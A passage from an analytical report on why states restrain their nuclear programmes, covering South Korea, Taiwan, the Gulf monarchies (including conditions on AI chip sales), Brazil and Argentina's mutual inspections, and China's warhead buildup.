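Park had other reasons to stop besides the threats. The CIA thought that his weapons agency's poor performance and the lack of any immediate need for a bomb strongly influenced him. Hayes and Moon give most weight to American reassurance. In August 1975 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, discussed with Park how American and South Korean forces could defeat a North Korean attack without nuclear weapons. A year later North Korean soldiers killed two American soldiers at the border, and the United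 States responded with warships and daily practice runs by B-52 bombers, a larger show of force than Park had expected. It is hard to say how much each factor contributed, but both the threats and the reassurance came from the United States.

### The work that continued after 1976

In January 1977 President Jimmy Carter ordered the withdrawal of American nuclear weapons and an infantry division from South Korea. That May, the South Korean press began to carry speeches about a South Korean bomb. In September, when the first 1,000 troops left, Park's weapons agency received permission to resume work on a longer-range missile. It test-fired one in April 1978. South Korea also bought laser systems that could have been the start of a small enrichment effort.

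In June 1978, however, the CIA searched carefully and found no evidence that South Korea was designing a nuclear weapon, stockpiling material for one or trying to acquire a reprocessing plant. Its analysts interpreted the public discussion partly as an attempt to make Carter reconsider. They thought the government tolerated the remaining research because it kept the nuclear option open without committing the country to anything. Park had therefore stopped the most dangerous work but kept some of the skills a later programme would need, which for this report's purposes is closer to delaying a weapons programme than to giving one up.

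Park Chung-hee's intelligence chief assassinated him in October 1979. General Chun Doo-hwan, who then seized power by force, badly wanted the Reagan administration to recognise his rule, so in 1981 he shrank the nuclear research institute and scrapped what remained of Park's weapons and missile programmes. But the halt was incomplete. In 2004 South Korea admitted to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, that its scientists had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982 and enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000.

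### Taiwan promises three times

The Kuomintang, which had lost the Chinese civil war, ruled Taiwan under martial law until 1987. China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, and Taiwan's military soon wanted one too. The physicist Ta-you Wu, science adviser to President Chiang Kai-shek, opposed an early plan. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan’s Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*, he played an important part in stopping it.

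Taiwan did other work under cover of civilian research. The Taipei Times (1999), drawing on research by David Albright and Corey Gay, reported that in 1969 Taiwan began work on uranium fuel, a reprocessing facility and a plutonium laboratory. Taiwan bought about 100 metric tons of South African uranium between 1972 and 1974. Canada supplied the Taiwan Research Reactor, which was the same model as the reactor that produced the plutonium for India's test.

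American intelligence analysts judged in 1972 that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to build and test a nuclear device. They doubted that it would test or stockpile weapons, mainly because a test might alienate the United States, on which its security depended. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) documents a series of later American protests, each of which led to a Taiwanese promise and then to new suspicions.

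In November 1973 Taiwan's foreign minister told American visitors that the government had definitely dropped the idea of buying a reprocessing plant. By the summer of 1976 the United States had what it considered conclusive evidence that the Institute for Nuclear Energy Research, which ran the reactor, was secretly trying to acquire reprocessing technology. That September Premier Chiang Ching-kuo, Chiang Kai-shek's son, gave his personal assurance that the effort would stop. Within months the institute was in contact with a Dutch firm about reprocessing.

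A visit by American experts in early 1977 deepened the suspicion. An inspector also found that the reactor's fuel pond had an exit outside international safeguards, through which someone could have removed used fuel. The Carter administration now demanded that Taiwan suspend the reactor, send its plutonium to the United States, end all work that could lead to weapons material and accept American control over its future nuclear facilities. Chiang gave way in April. Taiwan closed its "hot laboratory", which could handle plutonium, and shut down the reactor until the two sides agreed on a safer research programme.

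The third confrontation came in 1978, when American experts suspected a military institute of secret enrichment work. The State Department told its ambassador to ask for assurances covering enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water production (heavy water allows a reactor to run on natural uranium) at any site in Taiwan or abroad. Chiang, by then president, complained that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". But he gave the assurances and invited American nuclear scientists to work in Taiwan long-term.

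Burr suggests that authoritarian rule made these concessions easier, because Chiang could settle nuclear questions without regard to public opinion. But it did not guarantee that his subordinates would obey him. American officials thought that some scientists and technicians were still interested in weapons despite their leaders' promises, and the general in charge of the military institute openly opposed the government's policy. Outsiders who rely on a dictator's promise therefore also have to consider whether his scientists and officers will carry it out.

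### Chang Hsien-yi and the shutdown of 1988

In January 1979 the United States switched diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to the People's Republic of China and gave notice that it would end its defence treaty with Taiwan. At a defence symposium around that time, a senior Taiwanese official called for nuclear weapons and argued that Taiwan need not suffer by keeping its nuclear pledge too strictly. Others at the symposium disagreed.

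The reactor meanwhile kept producing used fuel. The two sides agreed in 1982 to move all of it to the United States, but Negroponte (1986), in *Taiwan Research Reactor (TRR) Spent Fuel*, told a colleague at the State Department that about 2,000 fuel rods were still in storage and that the reactor was adding 180 a year. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that Taiwan tried again in the late 1980s to build a secret plutonium separation facility.

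Washington learned of this from a CIA informant inside the programme, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of the research institute. Cheung recounts in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* that Chang defected to the United States in January 1988. Chiang Ching-kuo died the same month, and his successor, Lee Teng-hui, faced the American demands. Visiting American officials found a shielded facility for handling radioactive material, which violated Taiwan's earlier promises, although the Taiwanese had not yet separated any plutonium there. According to Burr, the Reagan administration insisted that Taiwan dismantle the facility, close the reactor and sign a new renunciation of weapons research.

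The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that by March the work had stopped and the reactor had shut down. The National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014* (2014) lists declassified papers from that spring and summer on decommissioning the reactor and moving Taiwan's heavy water to the United States, steps that were much harder to reverse than a promise.

Wealth cannot explain this sequence. According to Taiwan's official statistics, income per head rose from roughly $1,100 in 1976 to more than $6,000 in 1988, and the country remained at least as dependent on exports. Yet in 1988 Americans caught it preparing to separate plutonium again.

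### Trade or protection?

The timing of events in both countries fits dependence on an ally better than it fits growth.

| Country and period | American protection | Nuclear work |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1970–74 | About 20,000 troops leave | Weapons programme takes shape |
| South Korea, 1975–76 | Shows of support, then a threat to the alliance | Park drops the French plant and suspends the weapons project |
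| South Korea, 1977–78 | Carter orders a withdrawal | Missile work resumes, but the CIA finds no weapons design |
| South Korea, 1981 | Reagan reaffirms the commitment | Chun scraps what remains |
| Taiwan, 1976–78 | Defence treaty still in force; repeated American protests | Taiwan yields each time, but suspicious work reappears |
| Taiwan, 1980s | No defence treaty | Secret plutonium work begins again |

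Exports and incomes rose through almost all of this period, so they cannot explain the reversals. Solingen argued in 1994 that security could not explain them either, because the threats to countries such as South Korea and Taiwan had been more or less constant for over thirty years. But confidence in American protection changed, even if the threats did not. She also observed that Taiwan did not acquire nuclear weapons even after it lost its defence treaty, which suggests that a guarantee was not essential. The events of 1988 weaken this argument, since it took an informant and American intervention to stop the renewed work, but they don't refute it completely. Lee still gave way without a treaty, perhaps because Taiwan still needed American arms, reactor fuel and trade.

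Solingen's theory is better at explaining why threats to a growth plan built on foreign loans were so effective. Officials responsible for growth may also have argued for giving way. The CIA reported that in late 1975 opposition to the weapons programme emerged in South Korea's Economic Planning Board, its electricity company, its foreign ministry and the office of O Won-chol, who managed heavy industry for Park. This group is close to the coalition Solingen describes, but its decisive argument was the danger to the alliance. Hayes and Moon also warn that the CIA may have misread the politics, because other historians believe that O protected the programme.

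Dependence on an ally limits a state's nuclear program only if the ally is willing to use that dependence as leverage. Park's staff noticed that Israel received American military aid while the United States suspected it of building a bomb, and they concluded that Washington would eventually tolerate a Korean bomb too. They had some grounds for thinking so, because American policy had encouraged the spread of reprocessing technology until 1974. India's nuclear test in May of that year turned the United States and Canada against selling it.

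The most plausible explanation is that reliance on American protection determined when these governments sought a bomb and when they stopped, while their economic strategy gave the United States additional ways to hurt them. Neither factor depends on a government becoming more cautious because its people are better off. Under the definitions used here, both cases are imposed restraint.

### Support for a bomb in democratic South Korea

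South Korea has been a democracy since the late 1980s and is now rich, yet many of its citizens want nuclear weapons. The Diplomat's *South Korea’s First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023) cites a survey in which nearly 77 percent of respondents considered a domestic nuclear weapons programme necessary, and notes that the president had raised the possibility. In 2024, Geopolitical Monitor's *The Secret History of South Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program* put support at 60 to 70 percent. It attributed this support to North Korea's arsenal and to fear that Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, would withdraw American forces. Park had similar worries in the 1970s.

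These figures probably overstate what voters would accept, since survey respondents face no consequences for answering yes and a real programme could be very expensive. Hayes and Moon list the likely penalties, including sanctions, lost trade and the loss of uranium supplies for the country's power reactors. There was no sign in 2024 that the government planned to build a weapon.

The United States also still offers South Korea protection in return for nuclear restraint. In the Washington Declaration of April 2023, it promised closer consultation on nuclear matters and more frequent visits by nuclear-capable forces, while Seoul reaffirmed its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition*, interpret this as a sign that the United States has to offer more to keep South Korea non-nuclear. In January 2025 the US Department of Energy put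 South Korea in the lowest category of its list of sensitive countries, though a spokeswoman quoted by The Washington Times (2025) said this brought no new restrictions on scientific cooperation.

Prosperity has not removed the wish for a bomb in South Korea, which should be one of the clearest examples if wealth had that effect. Demand for one still rises with doubts about the American alliance, and the main change since the 1970s is that the country could now build a weapon much faster.

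### The Emirates sign and Saudi Arabia holds out

In 2009 the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in which it promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel on its territory. It had neither technology at the time. It also wrote the ban into national law. Diplomats often call these terms the "gold standard" because most American nuclear agreements do not include such a complete ban.

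In return, the Emirates could buy American nuclear technology and had a better chance of reassuring other suppliers. In December 2009 they chose a South Korean consortium to build four power reactors at Barakah, using a design that drew on American technology. The last reactor entered commercial operation in 2024. South Korea, which the United States had once pressed to give up a reprocessing plant, was now supplying reactors to a country that had agreed not to build one.

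The Emirates were already very rich in 2009, so their case looks more favourable to the argument for restraint after growth. But they gave up only the option of a programme they had not yet built. They had few nuclear engineers and no enrichment plant, and they could buy reactor fuel abroad for less than it would cost to make. The promise required little sacrifice from a small trading state that relied on American protection against Iran, and it brought an immediate benefit. Solingen's theory and dependence on an ally both fit the choice well.

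The promise also has an unusual condition. In a minute attached to the agreement, the United States agreed to give the Emirates terms at least as favourable as those of any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. If a neighbour gets a better deal, the Emirates can ask to renegotiate. Their restraint therefore depends partly on whether the Americans hold other governments to the same standard.

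Saudi Arabia has refused that standard for years. It wants the right to enrich uranium, and its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. In November 2025 the American and Saudi governments declared that they had completed negotiations on civil nuclear cooperation. Under American law, Congress must have time to review an agreement, and a chance to block it, before it takes effect. If the final terms permit Saudi enrichment, the Emirates will have grounds to ask for the same.

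Saudi Arabia fits neither explanation well. It is also a rich monarchy that lives by exports and depends on American protection, yet it held out. One likely reason is that it has more to bargain with. It is a far larger potential customer, the United States wants its cooperation on oil and regional security, and other countries would gladly sell it reactors. The reactor market has changed greatly since the 1970s. Anderson and colleagues report that of 33 foreign-built power reactors on which construction had started since 2000, the United States supplied four, while China and Russia supplied nineteen. Vietnam had already benefited from this competition. In 2014 it gave Washington only a non-binding statement that it would not enrich uranium, because Japan and Russia were willing to sell it reactors on easier terms.

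### American chips in the Gulf

The United States now also attaches conditions to selling the Gulf monarchies the scarce chips used to train and run advanced AI models. G42, an Emirati AI company with close ties to the ruling family, began to remove Chinese equipment from its systems after American officials raised concerns about the company's links to China. In November 2025 the American commerce department authorized G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, provided that both met strict security and reporting requirements.

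The leverage works much as it did with Kori-2. A government has tied its plans for growth to a product that one country largely controls, so it accepts intrusive terms to get it. But the nuclear agreement forbids the Emirates to operate an entire class of facility, whereas the chip conditions are meant to keep China from getting American technology and do not limit how powerful a model the Emirates may train.

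## Brazil and Argentina: nuclear programmes limited as military rule ended

Brazil and Argentina help to separate the effect of growth from the effect of democracy. They accepted nuclear limits as they were leaving military rule and while their economies were in trouble, and neither relied on an American guarantee against the other. South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, gave up nuclear work while their economies boomed and the United States helped to defend them.

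### Brazil's boom and the German reactors

The armed forces took power in Brazil in 1964 and ruled for 21 years. Brazil's output grew by an average of 11.1 percent a year between 1968 and 1973, according to Country Studies. Argentina, which alternated between military and civilian governments, grew more slowly but was already much richer. In 1969, income per head was about $3,300 in Brazil and $9,100 in Argentina, in 2010 dollars, according to World Bank data in FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for Brazil* and *Constant GDP per capita for Argentina*.

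Despite this gap, the two countries had similar nuclear policies. Both refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which their officials thought gave special rights to the existing nuclear powers. Both also wanted to master enrichment and reprocessing.

The boom made Brazil more ambitious. In 1975 it agreed to buy up to eight power reactors from West Germany, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. The United States objected. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter persuaded West Germany to withhold the enrichment and reprocessing technology, according to Spektor's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (2015).

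### Enrichment in secret

A 1978 American law blocked nuclear exports to countries that did not accept inspection of all their nuclear sites. Brazil and Argentina responded by stepping up enrichment work at home, some of it in secret.

From 1979 Brazil's armed forces ran a nuclear programme, later known as the "parallel programme", outside international inspection. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015) describes it using declassified documents and a three-day meeting of former officials. The army, navy and air force each had their own laboratories and budgets. Brazil bought small amounts of highly enriched uranium from China and centrifuge parts in Europe, and funded much of the work by trading uranium concentrate for Iraqi oil.

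Few documents about the programme's purpose have come to light. Spektor concludes that it aimed at low-level enrichment and that the armed services worked separately because they were competing for money. Some officers wanted a weapon, but the navy, which won the struggle for control, wanted nuclear-powered submarines. Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, navy minister from 1979 to 1984, said that building a bomb would be "stupid" because Brazil faced no threats (Debs and Monteiro, *Nuclear Politics*, 2016).

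The most suspicious evidence concerned Brazil's air force. In August 1986 the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* reported that the air force had drilled two shafts for nuclear tests at Serra do Cachimbo, in northern Brazil. The government told Argentina that the shafts were for nuclear waste.

Argentina's military government built a secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. It announced the plant in November 1983, weeks before handing power to an elected president. Argentine officials said they had started the project because US President Carter suspended fuel supplies for a reactor Argentina was building in Peru. The plant was only a pilot. A Brazilian diplomat studied the local electricity supply and concluded that the supply was too small for enrichment on a significant scale.

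Newer archival research suggests that Singh and Way overstate both countries' activities by dating their pursuit of a bomb until 1990. Americas Quarterly (2015) reports that neither was anywhere close to a full weapons programme. Their later limits therefore applied mainly to the option of building a bomb, although the Cachimbo shafts leave some doubt about how far parts of Brazil's armed forces meant to go.

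### The generals' accord of 1980

In the 1970s Brazil and Argentina quarrelled mainly about water, because Brazil was building the Itaipu dam on the Paraná River a few miles upstream from the Argentine border. The military governments settled the dispute in 1979. In May 1980 General João Figueiredo became the first Brazilian head of state to visit Argentina since 1935, and he and General Jorge Videla signed a nuclear cooperation agreement.

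Dunlap (2021), in *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina’s and Brazil’s Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980*, finds that lower-level nuclear officials had already made significant progress towards technical cooperation while relations were poor. Both governments were also under pressure. Argentina had nearly gone to war with Chile in 1978, Brazil faced rising debt and inflation, and both resented American restrictions on nuclear technology. Spektor writes that the generals saw cooperation as a way to protect their nuclear programmes.

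Under the agreement, the two countries would exchange information, materials and products for making and using nuclear fuel. It did not cap enrichment or set up inspections, and both countries continued their secret work. An American congressman, Paul Findley, had proposed in 1977 that they inspect each other's sites. Videla's government in Argentina was interested, but Brazil's government immediately rejected the idea.

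### Civilian presidents open the plants

Raúl Alfonsín, who became Argentina's elected president in December 1983, wanted closer relations with Brazil. In May 1984, while Figueiredo was still in power, a Brazilian diplomat informally proposed that both countries renounce nuclear explosions. Argentina agreed, but the Brazilian foreign ministry could not win support from the rest of its government and withdrew the idea. A year later Argentina proposed mutual inspections. Brazil, by then under a civilian president, declined and offered a working group instead.

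That president, José Sarney, had not won a popular election. He had been the running mate of Tancredo Neves, whom Congress chose as president but who died before taking office. Sarney still needed the backing of the armed forces. In November 1985 he and Alfonsín declared their nuclear programmes peaceful, and Alfonsín visited the Itaipu dam to show that the old quarrel was over.

Visits to more sensitive sites followed. In July 1987 Alfonsín showed Sarney the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. In 1988 Alfonsín toured Brazil's enrichment site, and Sarney visited Argentina's reprocessing plant. When Brazil mastered enrichment in 1987, Sarney sent an envoy, Rubens Ricupero, to tell Alfonsín before announcing it publicly. Ricupero later recalled that Brazil's nuclear establishment found it easier to accept a freeze once Argentina was no longer ahead.

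These presidential visits built confidence but could not establish whether nuclear material was missing. Brazil's 1988 constitution allowed only peaceful nuclear activities, yet parts of the armed forces continued the parallel programme.

Fernando Collor, who in March 1990 became the first popularly elected Brazilian president to take office since 1961, imposed firmer limits. That September, his science minister revealed that the armed forces had given Collor a secret 50-page plan for a nuclear weapons programme. Collor closed the Cachimbo test site the same month. In November, he and Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, explicitly renounced nuclear weapons and agreed to mutual inspections.

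### How the two countries inspect each other

In July 1991 the two countries created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Operators of nuclear sites declare what material they hold, and the agency sends inspectors from the other country to check the declarations with measurements, samples, seals and cameras. Most inspectors are experts who work in their own country's nuclear industry and join the agency for particular missions.

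Neither government can run ABACC, their joint nuclear inspection agency, alone. Each appoints two of the four members of ABACC's governing commission, and the secretariat has six Argentines and six Brazilians. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced, and 61 visits to check the design of facilities. ABACC carried out 119 inspections in 2025.

A purely bilateral system might fail if the two governments cheated together, so in December 1991 they signed an agreement that also brought in the IAEA. IAEA inspectors now work jointly with ABACC's. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

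Both countries kept the ability to enrich uranium, and their joint inspection agency, ABACC, had five enrichment facilities under inspection at the end of 2024. They have also resisted the Additional Protocol, which would give IAEA inspectors wider access. When Brazil opened an industrial enrichment plant in 2004, it refused to let inspectors see the centrifuges, citing the risk of industrial espionage. Inspectors are therefore better able to detect the diversion of declared material than to find a secret plant.

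### Growth came before the limits

| Period | Economy | Government | Nuclear decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–73 | Brazil booms; Argentina grows more slowly | Military in Brazil; military in Argentina until 1973 | Both stay outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| 1974–80 | Brazil still grows fast; Argentina nearly stagnates | Military in Brazil; military in Argentina from 1976 | Brazil's German deal; secret enrichment work; 1980 accord |
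| 1981–83 | Recession in both | Military in both | Argentina announces enrichment |
| 1984–89 | Brazil recovers, then stalls; Argentina grows poorer | Elected in Argentina; civilian but not popularly elected in Brazil from 1985 | Presidential visits; Brazil announces enrichment |
| 1990–91 | Recession in Brazil; Argentina recovers in 1991 | Elected in both | Brazil closes its test site; both renounce the bomb and create ABACC |
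| 1995–98 | Modest growth in Brazil; uneven growth in Argentina | Elected in both | Both join the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

Brazil expanded its nuclear plans during and just after its boom and limited them during a recession. It was still much richer in 1990 than in 1968, so the limits could still be seen as restraint after growth. The same can't be said of Argentina, where average income fell by more than a fifth during the 1980s and ended the decade below its level of twenty years earlier.

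### Democracy, market reform or an easier rivalry

The argument for crediting democracy with the limits is that every binding one came under civilian rule. Pereira (2017) finds that military officers dominated contacts between the two countries until 1982, and that civilians did from 1988. Alfonsín and Sarney used the nuclear visits to assert control over their armed forces, and a newspaper exposed the Cachimbo shafts.

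However, Brazil's parallel programme continued for five years under civilian rule, and the country mastered enrichment under Sarney. Personal choices mattered too. Former officials told Mallea and colleagues that Neves was more suspicious of Argentina than Sarney and might have moved more slowly. Democracy explains fairly well how presidents gained the power to limit their armed forces' programmes, but not fully why they wanted to.

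Solingen attributes the change to economic liberalization. The debt crisis had cut nuclear budgets, and finance ministries worried that suspicions about the programmes would put off foreign investors. Menem and Collor opened their economies around the time they accepted inspections. In 1993 Brazil's foreign and economic ministries pressed the lower house of Congress to approve the inspection agreements, although Collor's successor, Itamar Franco, was courting nationalists and the military.

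Solingen's explanation fits the timing of 1990 well, but Brazil's history cannot separate the effects of market reform from those of democracy, because the reforms began just as its first popularly elected president in decades took office. Argentina had been a democracy for six years before Menem's reforms, and Solingen treats its late acceptance of full inspections as a sign that earlier reformers were too weak. But Alfonsín had proposed mutual inspections in 1985, and Brazil had turned him down. Economic crisis alone does not explain the limits either, since Brazil achieved its enrichment breakthrough during the troubled 1980s.

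Some historians think the two countries were never close to a nuclear arms race. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) describes a political rivalry that never became a nuclear one. Spektor found that Brazilian leaders did not consider Argentina's nuclear progress threatening enough to require a response. Argentina accepted Brazil's explanation of the Cachimbo shafts and asked for no further reassurance.

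This account relies partly on the memories of diplomats, who tend to present the cooperation as smooth. Mallea and colleagues acknowledge this and checked the diplomats' accounts against documents. Their chronology includes signs of tension. In September 1985 a Brazilian general publicly supported building nuclear weapons, and the next month Argentina reported that a Brazilian military aircraft had twice flown over Pilcaniyeu.

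The weaker rivalry between Brazil and Argentina also can't explain their inspections by itself, because two governments that don't fear each other have little need to inspect each other. They did so partly to reassure other countries. Spektor argues that Brazil opened its sites to Argentina partly to resist stronger international controls. Outside pressure therefore affected the form of the limits, though no foreign government dictated them the way the United States dictated Taiwan's.

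The most plausible explanation combines all three. Neither country greatly feared the other, so they had little to lose by giving up the option of a bomb. Civilian presidents then had a political reason to rein in their armed forces, and market reform gave them an economic one. Growth helped pay for Brazil's nuclear ambitions but did not lead either country to limit its programme.

### Do only democracies restrain themselves?

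The 1980 accord shows that two dictatorships can calm a rivalry and start nuclear cooperation. It is much weaker evidence that dictatorships will restrain themselves, because the generals signed it while expanding their enrichment programmes, partly to protect those programmes from foreign pressure. They did not build a bomb, but this took little restraint because they saw no urgent need for one.

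Videla's interest in mutual inspections suggests that Argentina's military government might have accepted real limits if Brazil had been willing. Brazil's generals refused, so no one can know. Only civilian governments accepted such limits in this case, but this does not prove that only democracies can accept them.

Some interest in the bomb remained after the return to democracy. In the 2000s Brazil's vice-president, José Alencar, publicly argued that a nuclear weapon would be a valuable deterrent, and the president's office denied that this was official policy. But Brazil stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Argentine inspectors continued to visit its enrichment plants.

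## China's nuclear arsenal: small when poor, growing when rich

Unlike Brazil and Argentina, which gave up the option of nuclear weapons without ever building any, China has had them since October 1964, so any restraint has to show in how many it builds and how ready it keeps them. For decades it kept one of the smallest arsenals of the five recognized nuclear powers. It began expanding that arsenal rapidly around 2020, when it was far richer, which is the opposite of what we would expect if states limited their strategic technologies as they grew richer.

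### Warheads and income since 1964

| Year | Estimated warheads | Income per head (2015 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | First test | about $200 |
| 1974 | 75, plus tens of bombs for aircraft | about $300 |
| 1985 | 151 | about $650 |
| 2008 | 120 | about $4,700 |
| 2019 | 290 | about $10,000 |
| January 2023 | 410 | about $12,000 |
| January 2025 | 600 | about $13,000 |
| January 2026 | 620 | about $13,500 |

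*China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (Fravel and Medeiros, 2010) gives the warhead estimates up to 2008, and *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) gives the one for 2019. The later figures come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), as reported in *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) and Zee News' *How many nuclear weapons China has compared to US and Russia*. Incomes are rounded World Bank figures, and those matched with January warhead counts are for the previous year.

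The apparent fall between 1985 and 2008 probably reflects how the warheads were counted. In the 2000s the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear forces, halved its estimate of the Chinese stockpile to about 200 warheads, of which up to 130 might be deployed. The figure of 120 may therefore leave out warheads in storage.

Between 1985 and 2019, China's average income rose about fifteenfold, while its estimated arsenal less than doubled. Over the next seven years, income rose by about a third and the arsenal more than doubled. Economic growth did not prevent a large buildup, which came only after decades of rising income.

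China has never published the size of its arsenal, so outsiders have to estimate it. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) count launchers using official statements, military parades, other researchers' work and commercial satellite images, then judge how many warheads each type of missile carries. They also check whether China has enough plutonium and highly enriched uranium for that many warheads.

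The published estimates are not fully independent. Kristensen and Korda write both the SIPRI chapter and the Federation of American Scientists' estimates, so the two figures of 620 amount to one estimate. They also rely partly on the Pentagon. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (December 2025) put the stockpile in the "low 600s" through 2024. Kristensen and colleagues can reach that number only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new silos, many of which may still be empty.

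American forecasts of China's arsenal have been badly wrong in both directions. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency expected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, far more than China had by then. In 2020 the Pentagon expected the stockpile to double over a decade, and it doubled within about two years.

### A small force that can strike back

Chinese leaders wanted nuclear weapons mainly to deter a nuclear attack and to resist nuclear threats. Fravel and Medeiros call their approach "assured retaliation". On this view, a country does not need to match its enemy's arsenal if it has a few weapons that can survive an attack and then do unacceptable damage to the attacker. Mao Zedong told the journalist Edgar Snow in 1965 that China had no use for a large number of bombs. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping told Chile's foreign minister that China would stop developing nuclear weapons once it had the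 power to counterattack.

China also promised in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, under any circumstances. It promises not to use or threaten to use them against countries that have none. According to CSIS's *How is China Modernizing its Nuclear Forces?*, India is the only other state with a no-first-use policy, and India's policy has conditions.

A country with a small arsenal gives up little by promising not to start a nuclear war it could not win, and outsiders can't verify such a promise. But China has long kept most of its warheads in storage, away from the missiles. That made a sudden first strike difficult and China's promise somewhat more credible.

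China might not keep its promise not to use nuclear weapons first if it were at war. Chinese officials have said privately that China might use them in response to a conventional attack on its nuclear forces. The Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably consider using them first if defeat in a war over Taiwan threatened the Party's survival. But Kristensen and colleagues find little evidence that the government has abandoned the policy and think it would do so only in extreme circumstances.

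The doctrine limits how China would use nuclear weapons, but not how many it can have. In a November 2025 white paper, the government repeated that it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level that national security requires. It has never said what that level is, so it can enlarge its arsenal several times over without breaking any promise.

### Choice or lack of means?

If China was too poor or too technologically backward to build more weapons, its small arsenal was not self-restraint. China's ability to build more was different for warheads than for the missiles, submarines and aircraft that would carry them.

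Fravel and Medeiros note that China had enough nuclear material for a larger arsenal but never tried to match even part of the American or Soviet one. China reportedly stopped making weapon-grade plutonium in the mid-1980s. Zhang, who uses Chinese-language sources, writes that China's leaders stopped building weapons and producing nuclear material once they judged that the force could strike back at Soviet cities.

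Later events support this. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimated in 2023 that China had about 2.9 tonnes of plutonium and 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for weapons. Kristensen and colleagues wrote that this stockpile was enough for the recent doubling of the arsenal and perhaps for about 1,000 warheads. Most of the plutonium must have existed for decades while China had fewer than 300 warheads.

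Warhead design probably did not limit the arsenal after the early 1990s either. Zhang finds that the current buildup uses designs that Chinese scientists completed before 1996. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group that favours a stronger US nuclear force, cites a book by Zhang to argue that most Western analysts underrated Chinese warheads of that period. If the institute is right, China had good designs and spare material for about 25 years but still built few weapons.

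Lack of means explains much more about the missiles. China's first missile able to reach Moscow or Washington, the DF-5, entered service only in the early 1980s, and by the early 1990s China reportedly had four of them. They stood in fixed silos, and fuelling them before launch was slow and dangerous. China's only missile submarine never went on a deterrent patrol before its refit in the mid-1990s, and its bombers would probably not have reached their targets. China also had no system to warn of incoming missiles.

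Chinese leaders apparently chose to have few nuclear weapons, but they wanted a less vulnerable force than the one they had. In 1981 General Zhang Aiping, who became defence minister the next year, made survival under attack and faster preparation the priorities. The army could not achieve either for many years.

The army also lacked people to argue for a larger force. During the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval of 1966 to 1976, the Academy of Military Sciences lost about 70 percent of its authorized staff. The missile force produced its first systematic study of nuclear operations only in the mid-1980s, more than twenty years after China's first nuclear test. Secrecy kept other officials out of the discussion, and officers did not question Mao's and Deng's views.

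Poverty also influenced China's choice to keep its arsenal small. In 1975 Deng told missile officials, "We are unable to do too much, but to have it is useful." After the Gulf War of 1991, his successor, Jiang Zemin, preferred to spend on conventional forces. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) adds that earlier leaders had higher priorities and saw no immediate threat from abroad.

The cap on warheads therefore counts as self-restraint, at least from the mid-1980s. But the cap began when China was poor, and it depended on conditions that could change. Deng had said in 1981 that China would have more nuclear weapons if the other powers had more.

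### Silos, submarines and warning satellites

In March 2020 China started building three fields of missile silos in its northern deserts, with 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. It is also adding 30 silos for newer versions of the DF-5. Kristensen and colleagues call this the largest expansion of the Chinese arsenal ever. The 350 new silos outnumber Russia's silos and equal about three-quarters of the number of American intercontinental missiles.

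Nobody outside China knows how many of the silos are in use. The Department of Defense thinks China has loaded more than 100 of them with missiles. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several satellite companies and found no sign of widespread loading, though they may have missed it. American intelligence found that corruption had left some silos with lids that did not work properly. In 2024, China covered more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably to repair them.

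China has also expanded its other forces. It has six missile submarines and is building more. The six's previous missile could not reach the continental United States from waters near China, and China is refitting them with the longer-range JL-3. The number of launchers for the DF-26, a missile that can hit American bases on Guam, rose from 18 in 2018 to about 300. Most of these probably carry conventional warheads, but the DF-26 can also carry a nuclear one, so an enemy could mistake a conventional launch for a nuclear attack.

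Changes in readiness may matter as much as the size of the arsenal. China is developing the ability to fire its missiles after it detects an attack but before the enemy warheads land, which its officers call an "early warning counterstrike". According to the Department of Defense, infrared satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch, and a command centre gets the alert within three to four minutes. Large radars on the ground then confirm the warning, which gives the leadership a few minutes to decide. In December 2024 China practised part of this process by launching several long-range missiles in quick succession.

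Such a system makes it much harder for an enemy to destroy Chinese missiles on the ground. It also means a false alarm could start a nuclear war, a danger that China's old force didn't have. To launch so quickly, China would have to keep warheads on some missiles in peacetime. Kristensen and Korda estimate that up to 34 warheads may now be with operational forces. The rest appear to be in storage. Xi Jinping has also removed many senior officers of the missile force, which makes him less likely to entrust the force with many armed missiles.

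### Will China have 1,000 warheads by 2030?

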